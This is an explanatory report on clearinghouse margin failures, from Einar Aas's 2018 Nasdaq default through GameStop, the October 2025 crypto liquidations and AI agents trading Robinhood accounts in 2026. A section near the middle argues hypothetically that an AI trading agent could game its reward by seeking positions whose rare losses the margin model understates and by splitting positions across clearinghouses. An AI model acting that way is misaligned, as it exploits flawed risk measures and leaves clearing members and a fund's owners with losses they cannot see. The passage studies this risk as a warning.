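Aas traded futures on Nordic and German electricity. According to BIS's *Two defaults at CCPs, 10 years apart* (2018), he had bet that the two prices would move closer together, but weather forecasts and a change in German carbon emission policy pushed them apart.

The gap widened by €2.65 per megawatt-hour over the five trading days from 3 to 7 September, then by another €5.56 on Monday 10 September. The largest one-day change since 2011 had been €1.60, and the margin model covered a change of about €4, according to Nasdaq Clearing's *Further information regarding Member Default* (2018). Nasdaq demanded more margin that Monday, and Aas could not pay it all. Nasdaq declared him in default at 8:20 the next morning.

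Aas was his own clearing member, which is very unusual for a private individual, so no other firm had to pay if he could not. He was rich enough to have been Norway's biggest taxpayer in 2016, according to FIA's *Deconstructing a Default* (2018). Jeff Sprecher, head of the rival exchange group Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), told an FIA conference that self-clearing had removed a layer of defence, because the member overseeing the position was also the trader who held it.

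### The auction and the €114 million shortfall

According to Eurex, Nasdaq first tried and failed to hedge the position, then held an auction that succeeded on the second attempt. It invited only four of the 166 members of its commodities market to bid. Nasdaq said it kept the auction closed to avoid extreme price moves while it was still exposed to them.

The final loss exceeded Aas's collateral and default fund contribution by €114 million. Nasdaq's own capital covered the first €7 million, and the other members' contributions covered the remaining €107 million, about two-thirds of their fund. Members had refilled the fund by the following Monday.

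In Nasdaq's stress tests for the year to March 2018, the largest estimated loss above margin was €94 million from any one member and €116 million from any two. These figures come from public disclosures analysed in *Default at Nasdaq Clearing*, by the data firm Clarus. Aas's default alone cost almost as much as Nasdaq had estimated for two defaults.

The price move on 10 September was 39% larger than the margin model covered, but this explains little of the shortfall. *A tale of two CCPs* reports that one commodities member's loss exceeded its margin by €23 million, the most that quarter, and says the member was probably Aas. If so, a 39% excess implies that his margin was about €59 million. This fits Nasdaq's statement that his portfolio accounted for less than 5% of all initial margin in its commodities service, since the total had been about €1.5 billion in March.

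On these figures, about €91 million of the shortfall, more than Aas's entire margin, arose after the initial price move, while Nasdaq was trying to get rid of the position. Prices may have moved further against the position in those two days, and the bidders would have wanted a discount for taking it on. The estimate is rough because Aas's actual margin is not public, but *Spotlight on auction in €114m Nasdaq clearing blow-up* also casts suspicion on the auction.

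More bidders might have reduced the loss, but only if other firms could have handled such a large position. Travis Nesmith of the US Federal Reserve argued at the FIA conference that clearinghouses should consider the number of capable buyers in all their risk management. This would mean charging more margin when few members could take over a position. ICE Clear US encourages bids by using the default fund contributions of members who decline to take part in an auction before those of members who bid.

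### Why Lehman's much larger default cost less

When Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, it had 66,390 interest rate swaps with a face value of $9 trillion at a London clearinghouse. Closing them used only about a third of the margin Lehman had deposited, and neither the clearinghouse nor its other members lost anything.

BIS attributes the difference to the makeup of the two portfolios and their markets. Lehman's bought and sold positions were relatively balanced, and the swaps market was even larger than its portfolio. Staff could hedge the main risks and then hold auctions over several weeks. Aas had one concentrated bet that made up a large part of a market whose trading volume had been shrinking for a decade. Face value was therefore a poor guide to the damage each default could do.

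A member's ability to pay matters as much as the quality of the margin model. *A tale of two CCPs* reports that in the same quarter as Aas's default, a member of ICE Clear Europe had a loss that exceeded its margin by $1.2 billion. The member met the margin call, so nobody else lost money and the event received little attention.

### What the margin model missed

Nasdaq set margin on each contract to cover 99.2% of recent two-day price moves, and added a 25% buffer. It then gave Aas a 50% discount because Nordic and German prices usually rose and fell together. If each side of such a bet needed €50 million of margin on its own, the discount would reduce the total from €100 million to €50 million. This is reasonable when a gain on one side offsets a loss on the other, but both sides can lose at once if the prices move in opposite directions.

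Nasdaq's settings looked cautious against historical data. The €4 move the model covered was two and a half times the largest daily change since 2011. Clarus found that Nasdaq's tests of its energy margins showed only eight shortfalls in 46,065 observations, the largest €286,000. But such tests are little help in judging kinds of portfolio they do not include or price moves larger than any in the data.

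Nasdaq also charged Aas no extra margin for the size of his position. A clearinghouse that has to sell a large holding must either sell quickly, which pushes the price against it, or sell slowly and risk further market moves. Nasdaq's model assumed it could close Nordic and German electricity positions in two days. BIS said it was unclear why the charge was missing, but noted that some observers think competition between clearinghouses can influence margin. Chris Perkins of Citigroup told the FIA conference that some clearinghouses had cut initial margin by double-digit percentages in a year.

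After the default, Nasdaq raised its confidence levels and its margins on bets like Aas's. It said it intended the changes to move risk from the default fund to the owner of the position.

### The Swedish regulator's findings

Finansinspektionen, the Swedish financial regulator, gave Nasdaq Clearing a warning and fined it 300 million kronor (about $36 million). The regulator's *Warning and administrative fine* (2021) found serious failings before and after the default.

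Nasdaq required the same minimum capital from every member in a category, however large the member's positions were. It checked members' finances once a year, using their most recent annual reports. Until late 2018, its annual review did not cover their operational capacity. The regulator concluded that the clearinghouse should base a member's capital requirement on the risk the member creates, or at least limit the member's exposure.

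The decision also revealed that Nasdaq had hedged Aas's position in September 2018 instead of selling it. Nasdaq had auctioned new contracts that closely mirrored the position, so that gains on one roughly offset losses on the other. It kept both until June 2019, although its press releases had described the portfolio as "closed out". Nasdaq argued that the hedge was perfect. Finansinspektionen disagreed, because the contracts had different terms and paid out at different times, and ruled that Nasdaq had held them far too long.

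Finansinspektionen also punished Nasdaq for a separate margin error. Since 2015 the clearinghouse had failed to convert one type of contract from kronor to euros when offsetting it against others. On one day in November 2018, the error left margins about €50 million too low, with a single member accounting for €42 million of that. Finansinspektionen (2021) clarified that it had not established any causal link between the error and Aas's default, after some press reports connected the two.

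The regulator said much less in public about the margin model applied to Aas. Finansinspektionen's *Investigation concerning risk management* (2021) found deficiencies in the calculation of margins and the size of the default fund, but gave no details. The regulator closed that case without a penalty because Nasdaq had presented a plan to correct the deficiencies.

Nasdaq appealed the fine. It told Reuters that the default had shown room for improvement but that "our system worked", according to Buli. A court reduced the fine to 250 million kronor, and the reduction became final in October 2023, according to Finansinspektionen's *Nasdaq Clearing Aktiebolag receives a warning and an administrative fine*.

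Nasdaq has a point, because it kept operating and paid everyone it owed. But the other members had to find €107 million within days to cover one trader's losses. They later recovered much of that money. Nasdaq paid them about €20 million and put their final losses at 250 to 350 million kronor, or roughly €24 million to €33 million at the 2018 exchange rate.

### Losses too rare for value-at-risk to count

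Aas held a position that was hard to sell when prices made an unprecedented move. Each of these two problems points to a more general weakness in margin rules, which can be illustrated with simple numbers.

Suppose a trade has a 0.5% chance of losing $100 million and otherwise makes a small gain. Since the trade loses money less than 1% of the time, its 99% value-at-risk shows no loss. Its expected shortfall, the average of the worst 1% of outcomes, is a loss of about $50 million, because half of those outcomes are losses of $100 million and the other half are roughly zero.

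Combining trades can sharply increase value-at-risk. With three independent trades of this kind, the chance that at least one fails is about 1.5%, so the 99% value-at-risk rises from zero for each trade alone to about $100 million for the three together. A clearinghouse that measured each trade separately would calculate a value-at-risk of zero for each one.

A limit based on value-at-risk can also change how people trade. Basak and Shapiro, in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, modelled an investor who could buy insurance against any outcome and had to keep the chance of ending below a certain level of wealth under a limit such as 1%. The cheapest way to comply was to insure against moderately bad outcomes and leave the worst ones uninsured. Paying for that insurance left the investor with less money in the worst outcomes than an investor with no limit would have had.

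In their examples, losses in the worst outcomes were 1% to 10% larger under the value-at-risk limit than without any limit, and often two to ten times as large as under a rule that limited the expected size of losses. The value-at-risk limit therefore did nothing to reduce the losses that matter most to a clearinghouse.

Other researchers have challenged this result because it assumes the investor faces the limit only once, while real firms recalculate their risk regularly. *Optimal Dynamic Trading Strategies with Risk Limits* finds that the problem disappears in a model that treats the limit consistently over time. *Portfolio management with dynamic risk limits* finds that repeating a value-at-risk limit discourages extreme risks, though repeating a limit on expected losses works better. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou find that the possibility of sudden price jumps also makes the investor more cautious.

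This objection is strong for clearinghouses, which recalculate margin at least daily. Recalculation helps when a risk grows visibly, but it would not help with the trade that has a 0.5% chance of losing $100 million, because value-at-risk would be zero every day until the loss occurred.

### Positions split between clearinghouses

The cost of closing a position usually rises faster than the position's size. *Hidden Illiquidity with Multiple Central Counterparties* (Glasserman, Moallemi and Yuan, 2015) shows that charging for this cost creates a problem if a trader can use more than one clearinghouse.

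If the cost of closing a position, in millions of dollars, is the square of its size in billions, a $10 billion position costs $100 million to close. Each clearinghouse charges for the part it can see.

| | One clearinghouse | Two clearinghouses |
|---|---|---|
| Position at each | $10 billion | $5 billion |
| Extra margin at each | $100 million | $25 million |
| Total extra margin | $100 million | $50 million |
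| Cost of selling everything at once | $100 million | $100 million |

Splitting the position halves the charge, but a default would force both clearinghouses to sell into the same market at the same time, leaving them $50 million short. Ordinary margin for price risk gives traders no reason to split a position, because it is proportional to the position's size and the total is the same wherever they clear it.

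Each clearinghouse could correct the shortfall by assuming that the member has an equal position elsewhere and doubling the charge. The charge on each $5 billion position would then be $50 million. But a member that kept its whole $10 billion position at one clearinghouse would pay $200 million, twice the true cost.

Glasserman and colleagues also show that such a correction is stable only if the clearinghouses agree on how much a sale would move prices. A clearinghouse with a lower estimate can charge less margin and take business from the others. The position then ends up at the clearinghouse with the lowest estimate, which may be the least prepared for a default.

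Sharing information would be a better solution, but clearinghouses may not do it even in an emergency. According to *The aftershocks of Einar Aas*, other clearinghouses accused Nasdaq of breaking an informal agreement to tell them promptly when a member defaulted. Nasdaq probably kept quiet to avoid moving the market before its auction.

### How an AI agent could drift towards these positions

A fund might reward an AI agent for its return on collateral (its profit divided by the margin it uses) because collateral is expensive. This reward also favours trades whose risk the margin model understates.

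For example, suppose the agent can choose between two trades that each make $300,000 in an ordinary month. The model measures the first trade's risks well and requires $10 million of margin. The second trade has a 0.5% chance each month of losing $100 million, but the model does not capture this risk and requires only $2 million. In an ordinary month, the first trade earns 3% on its margin and the second earns 15%.

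Once the rare loss is included, the second trade loses an average of about $200,000 a month. But the loss has a 74% chance of not occurring in any given five-year period. If the agent's developers train it on five years of prices without such a loss, the trade appears to have made $18 million. The agent will learn to prefer this trade, and a human trader with the same bonus might too.

The agent could find such a position without understanding the margin model or intending to deceive anyone, provided its reward depends on how much collateral it uses and it has enough freedom to try different positions. If it can also choose where to clear its trades, the same reward would favour splitting a large position between clearinghouses. The fund's owners might see nothing wrong, because the agent would be making steady profits and paying every margin call.

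This argument is an inference from how the rules and the reward interact, not from observations of AI agents. Basak and Shapiro's investor exists only in a mathematical model. Aas was a human trader, and the regulators examined Nasdaq's rules rather than his reasons for choosing the position. Still, the mechanism requires only ordinary optimisation and an incomplete measure of risk, so it is worth taking seriously before an agent has much money to trade with.

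### What better rules would leave uncovered

A concentration charge, which is extra margin for positions that are large relative to the market, would have been the most useful protection against Aas's default. If a clearinghouse expects to hold a position for ten days instead of two, the basic margin formula requires about 2.2 times as much collateral, before allowing for a discount to buyers. Hester Serafini, head of ICE Clear US, told the FIA conference that her clearinghouse's charge would have covered the whole loss. She was speaking about a competitor, and ICE had not cleared the position, but the size of the auction loss makes her claim plausible. A concentration charge still does not account for positions the member holds elsewhere.

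Clearinghouses can also use a stress add-on, which is extra margin for a member that would lose much more than its collateral in an extreme scenario. For the trade with a 0.5% chance of losing $100 million, a clearinghouse that recognised the danger could demand most of that sum in advance. Nasdaq's stress tests had already found that one member could lose €94 million more than its margin. Nasdaq's disclosures do not name the member, but requiring even half of that amount as extra margin would have moved much of the risk away from the other members. However, staff have to think of the right scenario, and an agent that searches thousands of possible positions may find one that loses money only in a scenario nobody has tested.

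Replacing value-at-risk with expected shortfall would deal with rare losses that appear in the clearinghouse's data, but it would not have helped with Aas. The gap between Nordic and German prices had never changed by more than €1.60 in a day since 2011, so no two-day change in that period could have exceeded €3.20. Expected shortfall based only on those years would therefore have been below the €4 that Nasdaq's model already covered.

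Position limits restrict how much a trader can hold, so they do not require anyone to estimate probabilities. Aas was within his limits when he defaulted, according to Finanstilsynet's *Nasdaq Clearing AB* (2018). The Norwegian regulator had designed the limits to prevent disruption in the physical electricity market, and relied on margin to cover the risk of default. It later criticised Nasdaq's Oslo exchange for failing to monitor traders and their limits adequately, BusinessDay reported.

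A limit tied to a member's capital would be more relevant to default, and would apply to an AI agent whatever the margin model showed. It would need to cover the member's positions at every clearinghouse it uses. It would also need to account for other traders' positions, because ten firms whose agents each hold a modest version of the same position could be as hard to rescue as a single trader like Aas.

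## GameStop 2021 and crypto 2025: margin calls and forced sales that spread losses

Nasdaq Clearing asked Einar Aas for too little margin. A clearinghouse can avoid that mistake by demanding more as soon as a market becomes dangerous, but the firms that owe the margin must then raise the money quickly. If they sell what they own, or stop their customers from buying, they pass some of the damage to people who owed nothing. In January 2021, a margin call led the broker Robinhood to stop its customers from buying GameStop shares. In October 2025, crypto exchanges reportedly closed about $19 billion of leveraged positions within a day, mostly through automatic sales.

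### How a margin call can deepen a fall

Procyclicality is the tendency of margin requirements to rise in stressed markets, when cash is hardest to find. It occurs because the basic formula sets margin in proportion to volatility. When prices fall sharply, measured volatility rises and the clearinghouse asks for more margin. Traders without spare cash sell some of their holdings to pay it. Their sales push prices down further, which adds to their losses and raises volatility again.

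*Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2009) divides this process into two spirals. In a loss spiral, a trader who has borrowed to buy an asset loses capital when its price falls and has to sell, even if the margin rate stays the same. In a margin spiral, the rate rises, which forces the trader to sell more.

*Market & Funding Liquidity*, a set of lecture slides by Brunnermeier and Pedersen, uses the example of a trader who buys a $100 share with $90 of borrowed money and $10 of margin. If a fund with $10 million of capital buys one million of these shares and the price falls to $98, the fund loses $2 million. Suppose every $10 million of sales then lowers the price by another 0.5%.

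| | Margin stays at 10% | Margin rises to 12.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Capital left after the fall | $8 million | $8 million |
| Largest position it can support | $80 million | $64 million |
| Forced sale from a $98 million position | $18 million | $34 million |
| Further fall in the price | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| Further loss on the remaining shares | $0.7 million | $1.1 million |
| Next forced sale | $6.5 million | $7.6 million |

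The higher margin rate nearly doubles the first forced sale. The second sale is much smaller, so a single fund's forced sales soon end. Ten identical funds would have to sell $340 million in the first round, lowering the price by 17%. Each would then lose about $11 million on its remaining shares, more than the $8 million of capital it had left.

Higher margin does not always have this effect. In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model, margins are destabilising when lenders cannot tell whether a price has fallen because the asset is worth less or because there are temporarily too few buyers. Lenders who knew the fall was temporary could safely leave margin unchanged, but a clearinghouse rarely knows this at the time. A chart by Brunnermeier and Pedersen shows that futures margins rose in steps in the days after the Black Monday crash of 1987.

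### NSCC's demand on Robinhood

GameStop, a video game retailer, became popular with small investors on Reddit in January 2021. Its share price rose about 2,700% from its low on 8 January to its high of $483 on 28 January, according to Fortune's (2021) account of the SEC staff report.

Many of the buyers used Robinhood, a broker with its own clearing member at NSCC, the clearinghouse for American shares. Few of them had borrowed to buy, since fewer than 3% of Robinhood's funded accounts had margin borrowing enabled, according to its chief executive (Tenev (2021), in *Testimony of Vladimir Tenev*). Robinhood still had to deposit margin on purchases its customers could pay for in full, because share trades then took two business days to settle and NSCC guaranteed them in the meantime.

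NSCC sent its daily collateral demands shortly after 5 a.m. on 28 January. Robinhood's total requirement was $3.7 billion, according to a June 2022 report by staff of the House Financial Services Committee.

| Part of the requirement | Amount |
|---|---|
| Value-at-risk charge | $1.3 billion |
| Excess capital premium charge | $2.2 billion |
| Other charges | About $0.2 billion |
| Total | $3.7 billion |

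The value-at-risk charge had previously been $696 million, according to testimony quoted by Crowdfund Insider. The premium charge applies when a member's main margin requirements exceed its spare regulatory capital, and it rises steeply as the gap widens. NSCC uses it to discourage members from taking more risk than their capital can support.

Robinhood's chief legal officer told DTCC, NSCC's parent, that the firm could not pay. NSCC waived the premium charge for every member just after 9 a.m., before the market opened, according to *Written Testimony of Michael C. Bodson* (2021). The waivers totaled $9.7 billion that day. House staff concluded that Robinhood would have defaulted without a waiver.

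The $1.4 billion that news reports usually say Robinhood then paid appears to be its total requirement after the waiver. NSCC had notified Robinhood of a deficit of about $3 billion against a total requirement of $3.7 billion, so the firm must already have had roughly $700 million on deposit. It probably needed between $700 million and $800 million in new cash that morning.

Accounts differ on why the demand fell. The Congressional Research Service (2021) reported that NSCC reduced it when Robinhood agreed to restrict trading, and a source close to NSCC told Fortune much the same. Bodson, then DTCC's chief executive, testified that NSCC granted the waiver because exceptional volatility had caused the charges, and that NSCC never told any member to restrict trading. DTCC's head of financial risk told House staff that he learned of Robinhood's restrictions from Bloomberg. DTCC has an interest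 in appearing neutral, but its account is more convincing because firms other than Robinhood owed about three-quarters of the waived money.

### What the call did to customers

Between the first notice and the full waiver, Robinhood moved to stop purchases of eight volatile stocks, according to *Games of hazard*. Customers could still sell. The reason for the restriction remained after the waiver, because further purchases would have raised the value-at-risk charge again. Other brokers also restricted trading. The Trade reported that SEC staff found some were responding to NSCC's charges and others had systems that could not handle the volume.

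GameStop closed that day at $193.60, down 44.3%, according to a Republican staff memo for the House Financial Services Committee. Someone who had held 100 shares since the previous close lost about $15,400. The value of the GameStop shares held by Robinhood's customers fell from a peak of $2.6 billion to $1.2 billion the next day, though most of that drop could reflect the lower price rather than sales.

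The night before Robinhood's restrictions took effect, its head of data science warned that allowing only sales could make some stocks crash. By the end of the first week of February, GameStop's price was more than 86% below its peak. It is unclear how much of that fall the restrictions caused, because the price had risen so far that it would probably have collapsed at some point anyway.

At the clearinghouse NSCC, the total margin requirement rose to $33.5 billion from $26 billion the day before, according to FOW's *Musings on the GameStop saga*, and every member paid on time. Losses did exceed margin at OCC, the options clearinghouse, where a position in borrowed GameStop shares lost $2.01 billion more than its margin covered between 25 and 27 January. The previous record was $652 million, according to *GameStop frenzy triggered $2 billion margin breach at OCC*.

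Robinhood could have been better prepared. NSCC had published its formula for the premium charge, but Robinhood's spreadsheets did not include the charge. NSCC had kept the firm under closer surveillance since March 2020, but it had not told Robinhood or discovered the gap in the firm's planning. After the restrictions, Robinhood raised $3.4 billion of new capital.

The same problem could arise if AI agents trading for many of a broker's customers bought the same stock at the same time. Even if every customer could pay, the broker would still have to post the margin before the trades settled.

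### How crypto exchanges close losing positions

Robinhood had about five hours to respond to NSCC's demand and could dispute it, but traders on the large crypto derivatives exchanges have no such opportunity. The exchange monitors each trader's collateral continuously and automatically closes the position when the collateral runs low, which is called liquidation. Most of these traders trade perpetual futures, which are contracts that never expire. Regular payments between buyers and sellers keep the contract's price close to that of the underlying currency.

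In *Autodeleveraging*, Chitra (2025) gives the example of a trader who uses $1,000 of collateral to buy $10,000 of a currency. The exchange might start selling the currency when its price has fallen 9% and the trader has lost $900. The remaining $100 covers the cost of the sale, and anything left over may go into an insurance fund, a pool the exchange keeps for future losses. But if the price drops 12% before the exchange finds a buyer, the loss is $1,200, and the insurance fund has to cover the $200 that exceeds the collateral.

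When the insurance fund runs out, the exchange closes winning traders' positions to cover losers' debts, a process called auto-deleveraging. Most exchanges rank the winning traders by multiplying each one's percentage profit by their leverage, according to *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026). A trader with a 20% profit and tenfold leverage scores 200, so the exchange closes their position before that of a trader with a 30% profit and twofold leverage, who scores 60.

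An exchange can hurt traders who have hedged by closing their positions. Suppose a fund owns $10 million of bitcoin and has sold $10 million of bitcoin futures as a hedge. If the price falls by 10%, the fund loses $1 million on the coins and gains $1 million on the futures. If the exchange then closes the futures position, the fund may keep that gain, but its remaining $9 million of bitcoin is unhedged, and another 10% fall would cost it $900,000.

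### The liquidations of 10 and 11 October 2025

On 10 October 2025, President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods, and crypto prices dropped sharply. Exchanges began liquidating the positions of traders who had borrowed to buy. These sales pushed prices lower and brought more accounts to the point of liquidation. Losses exhausted insurance funds, and several large exchanges started auto-deleveraging at about the same time.

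CoinGlass, a crypto data company, counted about $19 billion of liquidations in 24 hours, including roughly $10 billion on Hyperliquid, $4.7 billion on Bybit and $2.4 billion on Binance. This ranking is doubtful because Binance is a much larger exchange than Hyperliquid, and Binance's live data feed showed at most one liquidation per second for each contract. The true total was therefore probably higher.

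Researchers can check Hyperliquid's figures far more easily. Its public records are detailed enough to reconstruct what happened to each account, as *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) explains. Outsiders cannot fully audit Binance's decisions. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026), which compares seven crypto crashes, notes that Binance no longer provides its detailed liquidation records for any date. The paper's analysis of price moves within the day therefore relies on indirect signs, such as changes in the number of open contracts.

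Chitra found from Hyperliquid's records that the exchange used auto-deleveraging more than 40 times and closed $2.1 billion of winning positions in 12 minutes. Compared with alternative methods, it took $45 million to $51.7 million more profit from the winners than it needed to cover the debts. Chitra's analysis also suggests that Binance overused auto-deleveraging far more, but this is much less certain without Binance's records.

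People still disagree about why the fall was so severe. Some think too many traders had borrowed too much when the tariff news arrived. Others put more blame on how Binance valued collateral. Binance accepted USDe, a token designed to be worth one dollar, and valued it at the price on its own exchange. That price fell to about 65 cents while USDe stayed close to a dollar elsewhere. Traders who had posted USDe suddenly had too little collateral, even if their bets had not changed in value.

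Binance paid affected users about $283 million but denied that the token had caused the crash, saying that the worst of the general price fall came before the token lost its peg. *Where does the criticality live?* calls the episode a "collateral-depeg cascade". The timing supports Binance's account of what started the fall, but the loss of collateral value could still have caused further liquidations. Outsiders cannot measure how many without the missing data.

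### How these exchanges differ from clearinghouses

Auto-deleveraging resembles the last steps of a clearinghouse's default waterfall, in which the clearinghouse reduces payments to those with gains or terminates their contracts. A crypto exchange has much less money to absorb losses before it resorts to auto-deleveraging.

| | Regulated clearinghouse | Large crypto derivatives exchange |
|---|---|---|
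| Who pays if a trader cannot | The broker, then the clearing member | Usually nobody beyond the trader's collateral |
| Collecting margin | Calls at set times, plus extra calls | Continuous checks and automatic sales |
| Shared protection | A default fund paid in by members | An insurance fund |
| Losses imposed on winners | After the default fund and further calls | As soon as the insurance fund runs out |
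| Who decides | Staff, under published rules | Mostly software |
| Highest leverage | About 10 to 15 times on CME index futures | Up to 125 times |

The leverage figures come from Chitra. At 125 times leverage, a 0.8% price move against a trader uses up all their collateral, so the exchange has to sell almost immediately. A clearing member can instead lend a client money overnight if it believes the client is financially sound.

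Chitra argues that no method of auto-deleveraging can keep the exchange solvent, preserve its future revenue and treat traders fairly all at once. Auto-deleveraging also creates moral hazard, because traders can take more risk when they expect the winners to cover their debts. Clearinghouses have a version of this problem, but their members bear the losses and can put pressure on one another and on the clearinghouse. Small traders on a crypto exchange have no comparable influence.

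### FTX's proposal to bring automatic liquidation to American futures

In December 2021 the crypto exchange FTX asked the CFTC, the US futures regulator, to let its American derivatives business offer leveraged contracts directly to the public. Its existing licence required customers to post the full amount they could lose. Under the proposal, FTX would recalculate each account's margin about every 30 seconds, day and night, and automatically sell part of a position when its collateral ran too low. No broker or clearing member would cover the customer's debt. Other clearinghouses had also asked about clearing leveraged trades without intermediaries, according to the CFTC's *Request for Comment on FTX Request for Amended DCO Registration Order*.

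FTX's executives said near-continuous margining would let the company assess and reduce risk in real time, according to CoinDesk's *FTX Withdraws US CFTC Derivatives Clearing Plan* (2022). Under the basic margin formula, a currency with 4% daily volatility requires margin of 9.3% of the position at 99% confidence if the clearinghouse needs a day to close it, but only 0.8% if it needs ten minutes. Closing a losing position sooner leaves a smaller debt, and traders have to tie up less money as margin.

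Frequent checks would also help against some runaway programs. If HanMag Securities' losses in 2013 built up evenly, a check every 30 seconds would have detected them before they reached 10 billion won, half the firm's capital, and the other members of the Korean clearinghouse might have paid nothing.

The main objection to the formula is that it assumes someone will buy. In October 2025 the crypto exchanges checked their traders' collateral continuously and still could not sell fast enough to avoid large debts. Automatic sales can also close traders' positions at prices that last only a few minutes. In the flash crash of 2010, someone who had bought E-mini futures at 1,142 with 5% margin would have run out of collateral at 1,085. Automatic liquidation would have sold those contracts close to the bottom, minutes before prices recovered, and made the fall worse.

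Having time also lets people use judgement. On 28 January 2021, NSCC's staff had several hours to decide whether its charges were reasonable, and they concluded that imposing them might cause several members to default together. A program that closed every account in deficit would instead have started selling Robinhood's portfolio.

The futures industry had its own reasons to resist the plan, since the members of its trade group, FIA, include the brokers that FTX would have bypassed. FIA (2022) told the CFTC that the plan had prompted a healthy debate. The CFTC never ruled on it. FTX collapsed in November 2022 after using customers' collateral for other purposes, and withdrew the request on 11 November, according to the CFTC's *LedgerX Withdraws Clearing Application* (2022). That misconduct is weak evidence about whether automatic liquidation is a good idea, but it shows the danger of letting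 one company run the exchange, hold the collateral and make the rules.

Automatic liquidation probably suits small accounts, because the market can absorb the sales and no one has to collect a debt from an individual. It is much riskier for positions that are large relative to the market, or for thousands of small accounts that hold the same asset.

### Trading at night and margin when banks are closed

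US stock exchanges are moving closer to crypto's round-the-clock trading. NYSE, Nasdaq, Cboe, 24X and MEMX planned to extend trading to 23 hours a day, five days a week, starting on Sunday 6 December 2026, according to *Equity exchanges prepare for 23/5 trading on Sunday* (Graham, 2026). The new session runs from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. New York time, when the existing early session begins, and trading then continues until 8 p.m. The exchanges still close at weekends and on holidays, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026).

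NSCC has extended its clearing hours from 8 p.m. on Sunday to 8 p.m. on Friday, according to Asset Servicing Times' *DTCC’s NSCC extends clearing hours to 24/5 model*. The extension was due to be ready in June, but in late May the industry still had questions about how circuit breakers would work overnight (Clancy, 2026, *Doubts linger over start date for 24-hour US stock trading*).

NSCC may clear trades for longer hours without collecting margin at night. If it keeps its published timetable, an AI agent that started buying by mistake at 9 p.m. could trade for nine hours before the first of the 15-minute checks and 13 hours before the morning payment deadline. Its trades would also move prices more easily than in the daytime because overnight volume is low. Overnight trading made up 0.8% of total volume in the second quarter of 2026, up from 0.1% in 2021.

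The difficulty is greatest at weekends, when CME's crypto futures trade but the banks through which clearinghouses normally collect cash are closed. Clearinghouses could collect more margin on Friday. For $100 million of bitcoin futures with 3% daily volatility, the basic formula gives $9.9 million of margin over two days and $14 million over four. Members would have to provide the extra money every week, even though many weekends are calm.

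A clearinghouse could instead accept digital tokens that traders can transfer at any hour. This would solve the payment problem, but a token's price can fall in a crash, as USDe's did on Binance in October 2025. Automatic liquidation would require no payment, but it could sell positions when most buyers are away.

### Do the remedies for procyclicality work?

The most common remedies collect more margin in calm markets so that it rises less in a crisis. Suppose a clearinghouse's model requires 4% of a position's value in calm conditions and 8% under stress. Three methods that European Union rules recognise would change those figures as follows.

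| Method | Calm margin | Stressed margin | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 8% | 100% |
| Add a 25% buffer and release it under stress | 5% | 8% | 60% |
| Give 25% weight to a past crisis that needed 12% | 6% | 9% | 50% |
| Never go below a long-run level of 6% | 6% | 8% | 33% |

The floor looks best here only because of the numbers chosen. If stressed margin reached 20%, traders with the floor would still have to post an extra 14% of their position's value. Murphy, Vasios and Vause of the Bank of England compared such methods in 2016 and found that all of them helped to some extent. The best settings depended on how regulators weighed sudden increases against the cost of higher margin in ordinary times.

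Experience in real crises has been less encouraging. Clearinghouses' initial margin requirements rose by roughly $300 billion in March 2020, although the European rules had been in force for years. The increase might have been larger without them. Nasdaq Clearing's 25% buffer also did not prevent Aas's default in 2018.

Another remedy is to let staff reduce a charge that would do more harm than good. Nobody defaulted after NSCC waived charges in January 2021, but House staff found that NSCC had reduced or waived 22% of its excess capital premium charges between January 2019 and February 2021. Most of the full waivers came in the turmoil of March 2020 and January 2021. Robinhood paid less than 1% of the $2.5 billion in these charges that NSCC calculated for it. A Robinhood executive had written that the firm was too big for NSCC to shut down. If members expect to avoid the charge in a crisis,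 they have little reason to hold more capital beforehand.

Trading halts give people time to find cash or reconsider, but exchanges halted GameStop 19 times on 28 January and the stock still lost 44% of its value. Emergency loans would address the cash shortage more directly. House staff proposed a lending facility for NSCC's members, priced high enough to discourage routine use. Such loans would help a solvent firm that needed a few days to raise money, as Robinhood did, but would only delay the failure of a firm that had lost all its capital.

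Faster settlement reduces the margin needed. DTCC estimated that settling share trades in one day instead of two could cut value-at-risk charges by as much as 40%, and the United States made that change in May 2024. A 40% cut would have reduced Robinhood's $1.3 billion charge to about $800 million. Faster settlement does not reduce margin on futures, which clearinghouses have to guarantee for months.

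A floor on margin also limits how large a position an AI trading agent can build before a crisis starts. If the clearinghouse never let margin fall below the level required at 1% daily volatility, an agent trading for a fund with $10 million could hold about $300 million of index futures in a calm market instead of $600 million.

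## AI agents with access to live trading accounts in 2026

The failures described so far involved people or programs with fixed rules. Since May 2026, customers of Robinhood, the broker at the centre of the GameStop episode, have been able to give a language model an account and let it decide what to buy. Professional firms mostly do not allow this yet. Robinhood's agents are therefore the clearest example of how existing protections apply to AI trading agents already in use, although the sums are small.

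### What Robinhood lets an agent do

Robinhood customers can let an outside AI system such as Claude or ChatGPT trade for them by connecting it to a separate account that they fund. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, the agent can read the balances, positions and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts, but it can trade only in the separate one. One of the company's sample instructions is to buy $100 of a stock whenever its price drops 2% in a day, which an ordinary trading algorithm could do. Another has the agent read news and industry reports, choose little-known companies that supply the AI industry and build a portfolio of them.

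The range of trades open to agents has grown quickly. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* describes an early version in which agents could buy shares and sell those they held, but not sell short. Robinhood soon added options, as The Information reported, and then crypto. By November, according to the comparison site Finder, agents on Robinhood still could not combine several options in one order, lend or transfer crypto, or trade futures. Webull, a competing broker, already let outside agents trade futures.

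In September Robinhood announced agents that run inside its own app, using an outside developer's language model. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* states that these agents need the customer's approval for each trade unless they switch the setting off. For outside agents, Robinhood (2026) described trade approvals as opt-in at launch, and Finder found that some customers still lacked access to them in November. A customer can also tell an outside agent to trade without asking.

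It is less clear whether an agent may trade with borrowed money. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, written for employees who tested the in-app agents before release, allows for a margin account, in which the broker lends the customer part of the purchase price. It includes a warning that the user could lose more than they put in. The terms for customers may differ.

The testing agreement also allows automations, which are tasks that can run as often as once a minute and place trades each time. Disabling the agent stops new orders but, unlike a full kill switch, does not cancel those Robinhood has already received.

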